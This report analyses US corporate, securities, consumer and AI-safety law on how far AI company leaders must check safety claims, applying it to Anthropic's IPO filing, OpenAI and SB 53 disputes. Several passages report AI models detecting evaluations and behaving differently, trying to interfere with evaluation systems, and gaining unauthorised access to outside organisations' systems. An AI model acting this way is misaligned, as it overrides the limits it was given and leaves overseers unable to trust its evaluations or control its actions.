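Whether an auditor must register will depend largely on what counts as a "covered AI audit". The definition includes audits of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether OpenAI follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 would probably qualify, but a test of how well one of its models can write malicious code might not. METR's work at Anthropic involves both kinds of work, so METR may need to register for some projects and not others.

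Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward some of the deadlines. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state must complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether frontier developers should have verifiers on site and whether outsiders should verify their safety filings. If California made such checks compulsory, it would close the largest gap in SB 813, which lets a company with something to hide choose not to hire a verifier.

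### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would make outside checks compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to give its auditor timely access to records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

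An auditor would check the company against its own framework, but the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising very little. The auditor would also have to assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had real authority.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face the harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably qualify. A licensed verifier would have to judge whether each developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No one, including accountants, has an established method for reaching such a conclusion. The verifier would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented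 disaster and weigh it against benefits that are also uncertain.

Verifiers would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. They could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it also gives them a reason to report every conceivable problem, and directors could then miss the few serious warnings.

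The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who worked with Obernolte on the original draft. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all frontier safety laws, as examples of the laws the bill targets. AB 1405 might survive at least in part, because its duties fall on auditors, not developers.

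The state laws stand for now. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could join a larger package eligible for a floor vote in December.

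## When do company and securities law require leaders to check a safety statement?

Under US law, how much a leader must do to check a safety statement depends on the leader's role, where the statement appears and who relies on it. A director can usually rely on a safety statement that the chief executive makes in a board meeting. But if the company repeats that statement in the document it uses to sell shares to the public, the director may have to prove in court that they investigated it.

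### When directors can take an executive's word

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on information from officers, employees and board committees. Directors are also protected when they rely in good faith on outside experts, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A director who approves a release because the head of safety presented a favourable test report has a strong defence if the report is wrong. Section 141(e) mentions only directors, so an officer who passes on the same report cannot invoke it.

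The leading case on the limits of this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. Neither he nor the directors had studied the merger agreement, and nobody asked how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent, and wrote that a report protects directors only if it deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance."

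A board is in a similar position if it hears "the safety team has cleared the model" and approves the release without asking for a document, a date or a name. But its members would probably not have to pay for the mistake, because since 1986 Delaware has allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have done so. Since 2022 companies have also been able to give senior officers a narrower exemption, though neither exemption covers bad faith.

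A director's good faith depends on what the director knows. Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that three products had passed a safety review, and Helen Toner later learned that only one had. A director who knew this would find it much harder to justify relying on Altman's next unsupported assurance.

### The duty to have a warning system

Directors must also try in good faith to set up a system for reporting problems to the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery held this in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Under later decisions, directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems reported through it. Lawyers call lawsuits on either ground Caremark claims.

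*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to product safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years, but according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell replied that it complied with food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Model safety seems just as central to a company that sells little besides frontier models.

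The Boeing case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The complaint said that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints, and that managers decided what the directors heard. The Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to continue, partly because they had treated the first crash as a public relations problem rather than a warning about the aircraft. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

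*Clovis Oncology* (2019) is closer to a dispute about a safety test. Clovis was developing a cancer drug, and its clinical trial rules allowed it to count only confirmed responses to treatment. According to the complaint, managers also counted unconfirmed ones, and the board saw reports that revealed this but did nothing. The court let the claim proceed. The directors of an AI company could face a similar accusation if board papers showed that executives had left failed runs out of a published test score.

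The Court of Chancery held in January 2023 that officers have a duty of oversight too, in a case where shareholders accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring sexual harassment. An officer must usually watch for red flags within their own area and report them upwards. A head of safety would therefore be responsible for safety warnings, while a chief executive is normally responsible for the whole company. That March, the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings, though imperfectly.

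### Why oversight claims usually fail

The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were neglecting their duty. A director who asked a few weak questions and misunderstood the answers has not acted in bad faith.

The shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so before they can demand emails and testimony, they must either ask the board to bring the case or give detailed reasons why most directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. They can inspect some company records, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed that right mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If the chief executive misled the directors orally and nobody wrote it down, those documents may contain nothing useful.

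Caremark claims are also hard to win because successful ones have mostly involved breaches of law, while courts leave judgements about business risk to directors. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a Caremark claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a severe cyberattack. The full board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity. The court considered this poor oversight, but two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company broke the law. Statutes that require AI developers to follow their safety frameworks could make such claims easier to win, since violating a framework would then be illegal.

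OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board committee for safety, so a shareholder could not easily argue that either company has no reporting system. A claim that directors ignored red flags is more realistic, but it requires that the directors saw them. OpenAI's security staff received alerts weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company says even the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents were doing. Directors can't have consciously ignored an alert they never heard about, though they would find that harder to argue about a similar alert now.

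### Selling shares to the public

Federal law requires much more checking when a company offers shares to the public. The company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

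Buyers generally don't have to show that they read the document or that anyone intended to deceive them. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". The company can't defend itself by showing that it checked carefully, but it can argue that the error was unimportant, that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss.

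Directors, the officers who sign the document and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by proving that they made a "reasonable investigation" and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The standard is the care that a prudent person would take in managing their own property. For a section that a named expert prepared or certified, such as the audited accounts, defendants other than that expert need only show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt it. This lighter test would apply to a safety claim only if the filing attributed the claim to an expert who had consented to take responsibility for it. Quoting a favourable sentence from an outside evaluator's public report would not be enough.

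*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows how strictly a court can apply the defence. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, went bankrupt after selling bonds. One director had joined the board about a month before the offering and had relied on assurances from the company's officers. The court held him liable, reasoning that a prudent person would not risk their own money on the word of near strangers. The underwriters' lawyers had asked sensible questions but had not read some important minutes and contracts. The judge wrote that underwriters must make "some reasonable attempt to verify the data submitted to them".

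In the WorldCom case (2004), banks that had sold about $17 billion of the telephone company's bonds argued that they could rely on its audited accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. WorldCom's reported costs for using other companies' networks were suspiciously low compared with those of its competitors. The judge held that a jury could treat the low costs as a red flag that required the banks to investigate even audited figures. The remaining banks settled, and investors eventually recovered more than $6 billion.

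An underwriter could apply the same reasoning to a safety score. If a developer reports that its model almost never obeys dangerous requests, while similar models from other companies often do, the underwriter should ask how the developer ran the test. The model may be better, but nobody should assume so just because the company's summary is well written.

### Statements elsewhere

Most safety claims appear in system cards, interviews and blog posts, not in registration statements. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits anyone from making a false or misleading statement of an important fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It applies to private companies that raise money from investors as well as to listed companies. It covers half-truths, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that saying nothing at all does not violate it.

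Here the investor must prove that the speaker intended to deceive or, in the view of the federal appeals courts, was reckless. Negligence is not enough. A private investor's complaint must also give specific facts that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation.

In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a federal appeals court in New York explained how failing to check can amount to recklessness. The clothing chain AnnTaylor and its chief executive, Sally Kasaks, had told investors that the company's inventory was under control. The complaint alleged that executives knew it was keeping old, hard-to-sell clothes in warehouses without marking down their value. The court let the case continue. Summarizing earlier cases, it said investors can show fraudulent intent if executives knew facts that contradicted their statements or "failed to check information they had a duty to monitor".

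That phrase is narrower than it may sound. Investors must identify the reports or other information that the executive should have looked at, so an unchecked statement isn't automatically fraud. Suppose a chief executive says that a model passed all its safety tests when it had failed one. The investors' case would be fairly strong if a report of the failure sat unread in the chief executive's inbox and company policy required them to review it, but weak if an engineer had mentioned the failure only in a private message to a colleague. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also require "deliberate recklessness", which is closer to intent than ordinary recklessness is.

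### Opinions, boasts and promises

"The risk is low" is an opinion, and a sincere opinion can still mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case about a pharmacy company's belief that its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can imply facts about how the speaker formed it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will normally assume that it asked a lawyer or made another serious inquiry. The statement may be misleading if the company did neither and didn't say so.

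A company that states in a prospectus that it believes its model poses little risk of helping anyone build a biological weapon similarly implies that qualified people have tested this. If they tested only an older model, the company should say so. But the court also held that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer. In a later case, *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had expressed optimism about getting a treatment approved but had not disclosed that regulators had criticised the design of its trials. The company won, partly because sophisticated investors expect regulators and companies to have such discussions. An AI company might use this argument if it did not disclose an evaluator's criticism. The argument would be less persuasive if the evaluator had rejected the company's conclusion.

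Vague praise such as "We take safety very seriously", which lawyers call puffery, rarely leads to liability because courts assume that investors do not rely on it. A statement like "We test every model for cyberattack skills before release" is not puffery, because somebody can check it. Leaders who speak only in generalities therefore face less legal risk than leaders who give useful details, which unfortunately discourages leaders from giving them.

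Under a 1995 statute, investors generally cannot sue a listed company over a promise, forecast or other forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, or companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC. Courts can still consider warnings in those cases under an older doctrine. Neither rule protects a claim about the present, such as a statement that a safeguard is already working.

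### What chief executives certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign certifications with every quarterly and annual report. Under section 302, they certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no false statement of an important fact, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, which are the procedures for getting information that belongs in the report to the people who write it. Section 906 makes it a crime to knowingly certify a report that does not comply, with up to 20 years in prison if the false certification was wilful.

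The certification about false statements covers everything in the report, including any description of a safety incident. A company might also have defective disclosure controls if its security team had no way to tell the people writing the annual report about a serious break-in. But the certificates do not cover system cards, interviews or board briefings, and the phrase "to their knowledge" helps an executive who honestly did not know a statement was false. The yearly audit of internal controls under section 404 concerns financial reporting, so the auditor does not check whether a safety test was sound.

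The certifications do not apply to an IPO registration statement either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, will probably sign his first certifications with the annual report for 2026.

### SolarWinds: public claims against internal assessments

The closest precedent for a dispute about a system card is a cybersecurity case, the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds. In December 2020, SolarWinds announced that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network software, Orion. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

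For years SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website, in which it claimed to use strong passwords and limit who could reach sensitive systems. According to the SEC, employees had privately described much weaker security. An engineer had warned in 2018 that the remote access setup was "not very secure", and Brown had described serious weaknesses in presentations.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, and found the risk warnings in its SEC filings sufficient. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls, and found that misjudging the seriousness of two earlier incidents did not by itself show that the company's disclosure controls were defective.

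But the judge allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to continue. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too, and its claims about passwords and access were specific enough to be proved false. So an AI company could not safely assume that securities law doesn't cover a system card written for researchers and users. The evidence in a case about a system card would be similar: the published sentence, the internal assessment from the same period, and proof that the speaker had seen that assessment.

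The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. In the July ruling, the judge had assumed that the SEC's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and other judges do not have to follow that ruling.

### Anthropic's registration statement

The rest of this discussion applies these rules to an example, the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, as journalists have quoted and described it. This is not a finding that Anthropic, its directors or its banks did anything wrong.

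Anthropic priced the shares in its offering at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, stood to earn $550 million. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

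Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a further warning that the company might discover some of a model's abilities only after the model was in use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports Anthropic's admission that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

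#### The admission about evaluations

In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic wrote that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" seriously limits how well the company can judge whether a model is safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. According to IBTimes UK, the October filing also stated that models had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate them, which could make an evaluation too positive.

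A warning like this helps Anthropic under *Omnicare*. If the company gives a favourable opinion of a model's safety elsewhere in the document, investors know that the opinion has a weaker basis than a list of passed tests might suggest. The warning would not excuse a false statement of fact, such as a claim that the company had run a test when it had not.

The word "potential" could still cause difficulty. Federal appeals judges in California have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. An investor could argue that "potential" understated a known problem, if the word was still there when the registration statement took effect.

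This argument looks weak. The draft sentence describes the limitation as one that already exists, Anthropic had published the underlying finding, and the October filing described real attempts to subvert oversight. Anthropic also wrote in a paper that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates the paper to 13 November, five days before the pricing. SolarWinds allegedly reassured the public while its staff worried in private, whereas Anthropic's public documents on this subject are at least consistent with one another.

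#### Statements that somebody could check

The filing's more reassuring statements deserve closer checking. The filing describes tests in which four models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, and they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

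That sentence describes what an investigation found, so it could be literally true even if the investigation was poor. It might still be misleading under section 11 if, for example, the investigators had read only a small part of the logs and the filing did not say so. When METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face break-in, their first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Anthropic would be liable for a misleading sentence even if the people who wrote it were honest.

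A director or bank that wanted to rely on the "reasonable investigation" defence would have to check the evidence for the sentence. They could ask which records the investigators had read and which were missing, and compare the account with what the evaluation partner and the affected organisations knew. A bank without the expertise to read the logs could hire someone who has it. Reading only Anthropic's own summary of the incident would probably not satisfy the standard in *BarChris*. Still, no court appears to have decided how much investigation a statement about an AI model's behaviour requires. The banks may well have made these checks in private.

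Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes another positive claim, that Anthropic has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes designed to block misuse. If the filing uses the word "strict", that word is close to puffery. The claim that the programmes exist is factual, and a bank could confirm it by choosing some customers with special access and checking how Anthropic approved them. "Designed to block misuse" describes a purpose, so one successful misuse would not make it false.

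In the filing, Anthropic also promised to keep testing models before release, but did not guarantee that its measures would succeed, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. The 1995 protection for forward-looking statements does not cover IPOs, so Anthropic cannot use it here. But a promise is normally misleading only if the company did not mean to keep it or knew that it couldn't. An internal plan to release an untested model could be evidence of this, but nothing in the coverage suggests that one exists.

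The newsletter thezvi instead criticizes the filing's tone, arguing that Anthropic downplays the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. That may be fair, but an investor who sues must identify a specific false statement, or a specific fact whose omission makes a statement misleading. That would be hard here because the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

#### Claims outside the filing

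Anthropic's August risk report may be a better comparison with SolarWinds. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but left out the doubts it had included in the private version. Section 11 applies to that claim only if the registration statement repeated or incorporated it. Otherwise, an investor would need to use Rule 10b-5.

Such a case would be difficult. The sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had shown METR both versions, which would be unusual if it were hiding something. A loss would also be hard to prove, because shareholders might see faster research as good for the business, even though METR thinks it makes a catastrophe more likely.

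The founders' personal gain would not help an investor's case much either. WGCU reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the public offering, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. Courts sometimes treat sales by executives as a sign of motive, but these sales were part of the offering and amounted to little more than 1% of a combined stake that Khaleej Times values at nearly $150 billion.

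#### Who could sue, and for how much

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, so lawsuits are one of the few ways they could hold its leaders to account. Damages under section 11 start with what the buyer paid, up to the offering price of $83, and subtract the price at which the buyer sold the share before suing or its value when the suit began. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning and later sold at $60 could claim at most $23 of the $51.50 loss. If all 980 million shares had lost $23 because of a misleading statement, the total would be about $22.5 billion. At the first-day close of $97.17, nobody had a loss that section 11 would cover.

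Buyers also have to show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is normally easy in the first months after an IPO, because lock-up agreements stop insiders from selling. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that about 3.6 billion Anthropic shares could be sold before the main lock-ups end, including up to 10% of non-founder employees' holdings from the first day. Someone who bought on the exchange may therefore be unable to prove where their shares came from, while a fund that bought from the underwriters at $83 could prove this easily. Companies such as Google and Nvidia that bought $26 billion of shares in a separate private sale would generally have to rely on other rules, including Rule 10b-5.

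No investor lawsuit over the offering appears to have made the news by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of the filing's quality, since investors have up to three years to sue under section 11 and usually wait until the price has fallen. The class action described in Mint's *Anthropic AI subscription controversy* is about usage limits for paying Claude customers, not safety or shares.

### OpenAI's plans

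OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, partly because safety work remained, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. After Anthropic's debut in November, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* still gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for OpenAI's listing.

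Liability under section 11 begins only when a registration statement takes effect, so a draft creates none. OpenAI's directors and future underwriters therefore have time to investigate the company's safety claims, including its account of the Hugging Face break-in, before they become responsible for them. Rule 10b-5 already applies to OpenAI's private share sales, including the one in March that raised $122 billion. An executive who told those investors that a model had passed a safety review could face a fraud claim if the executive knew that it had not or recklessly ignored the evidence.

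The table compares the rules. "Reporting companies" are those that file regular reports with the SEC.

| Rule | Who is bound | Inquiry expected | State of mind that creates liability | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of care | Directors and officers | Enough to make an informed decision | Gross negligence | For directors, good-faith reliance under section 141(e); often an exemption from damages |
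| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors; officers, mainly within their own areas | A reporting system for central risks, and a response to red flags | Bad faith | A genuine effort to oversee, even if it failed |
| Section 11: the company | The company that issues the shares | No amount of checking excuses a false statement | None required | The error was unimportant, the buyer knew the truth, or something else caused the loss |
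| Section 11: individuals and banks | Directors, officers who sign, and underwriters | A reasonable investigation, except for experts' sections without red flags | None that the buyer must prove; in effect, negligence | Proof of the investigation and of a reasonable belief |
| Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who makes a statement in connection with buying or selling securities | No general duty, but failing to check what one had a duty to monitor can be reckless | Intent or recklessness | An honest belief; for some forecasts, the 1995 protection |
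| *Omnicare*, on opinions | Those liable under section 11 and, in many courts, Rule 10b-5 | The inquiry that a reasonable investor would assume from the context | The same as under the rule that applies | A sincere opinion whose basis the speaker did not misrepresent |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certifications | Chief executives and chief financial officers of reporting companies | A review of each periodic report and an evaluation of disclosure controls | For the criminal offence, knowledge that the report does not comply | The certificate was accurate to the signer's knowledge |

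## What checking do consumer law, AI statutes and court rules require?

Securities law protects investors, but most people who hear an AI company's safety claims are its customers or members of the public. Consumer law protects customers, and since January 2026 California has also banned false statements about catastrophic risk. Once a dispute reaches court, procedural rules require lawyers and executives to check what they tell the other side.

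### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in American commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The commission requires more when a claim is objective, meaning that evidence could prove or disprove it. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, it held that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it, although it dismissed the complaint against Pfizer. Lawyers call this the substantiation rule. A company can break the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true, because it made the claim without evidence.

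An advertiser who claims a certain level of proof, as in "independent tests show", must have at least that level of proof. For other claims, the FTC weighs six factors from a 1984 policy statement to decide how much proof is needed. The table applies them to a hypothetical claim by a chief executive, "this model is safe for teenagers."

| Factor | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | It concerns safety, which parents can't easily check for themselves |
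| Product | A chatbot that can talk with minors privately and at length |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Self-harm or death in the worst cases |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Parents could choose a safer product, so the rule should leave room for honest claims |
| Cost of getting evidence | Affordable for a large developer, though long studies of teenagers are slow and raise ethical problems |
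| What experts would expect | Probably tests designed with specialists in adolescent mental health; they have no settled standard |

Most of these factors call for strong evidence. For claims about health and safety, the FTC usually wants "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means objective tests by qualified people using methods that experts in the field accept.

Parents would reasonably expect "safe" to mean more than a high refusal rate on a list of dangerous questions, though not a guarantee that no teenager could ever come to harm. The company should test long conversations as well as single requests, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The company should also know how often its system misclassifies teenagers as adults. When it changes the model, it needs new evidence or a good reason to think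 the old results still apply.

The company would also have to account for unfavourable studies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning, followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The researchers were looking for failures, so their study doesn't show how often ordinary teenagers get such answers. But a company that knew about the study and had no response to it would struggle to show a reasonable basis for calling its product "safe".

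A company can reduce the evidence it needs by wording a claim carefully. The web address of an OpenAI post cited in the complaint contains the words "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To support that claim, OpenAI would need to show that its protections reduce harm and are on by default, which is easier than showing that the product is safe.

The FTC has applied the rule to an AI product. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. Workado settled and agreed to have evidence for future claims, so no court ruled on the accusation.

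Chief executives can be personally liable too. A court can issue an order against someone who took part in the deception or had the authority to stop it. To make that person pay, the FTC must generally also show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected a falsehood and avoided finding out. A chief executive who deliberately leaves a worrying test report unread therefore takes a legal risk.

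### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, The Pulse of NH reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

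Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover records of security incidents and safeguards as well as some marketing materials. With these documents, investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time.

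The latest news, from late October, is that the FTC has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. This markets report relies partly on Axios, so it deserves some caution.

The FTC has demanded documents, but as of 1 October it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It does not appear to have announced one by early December. Even if it does, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it.

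### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The prohibition applies even if no one bought anything. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

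The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A claim that a model is "safe for teenagers" would therefore normally fall under consumer law.

The ban does not apply if the company made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely announces that staff ran every required test, but hasn't asked anyone, has probably met only the good-faith condition. The exception gives leaders a strong reason to check before they speak, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough, and no court appears to have decided that.

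Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable. The company pays the penalty even if the chief executive made the statement. A public finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had misled people about catastrophic risk would probably cost it far more than the fine.

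A company could violate the ban by lying about an incident to exaggerate how well it manages catastrophic risk, even if it did not have to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that one such incident, the Hugging Face break-in, fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely but has higher penalties for repeat violations. These penalties are still much lower than those in the bill legislators passed in 2025, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act has far larger fines, but its specific penalty for misleading information applies to what a developer tells the European Commission in response to a request, so a misleading interview would not trigger it.

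| Law | Statements covered | Can a careless falsehood lead to a penalty? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the company's framework | Yes, if the statement was unreasonable | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
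| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that the Commission requested | Yes, because the act covers negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. It is odd that a company risks so much more for misleading a regulator than for misleading the public, since only the regulator can demand the underlying documents.

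### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* was more cautious, stating that the company was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards" but had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

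The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group cited a passage in the framework that requires special protections for models with High cybersecurity capability, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before deployment.

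OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had said in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This criticism is fair, because a company should not wait until the last minute to choose a reading that benefits it. In OpenAI's favour, it published its reading with the model instead of waiting for a complaint.

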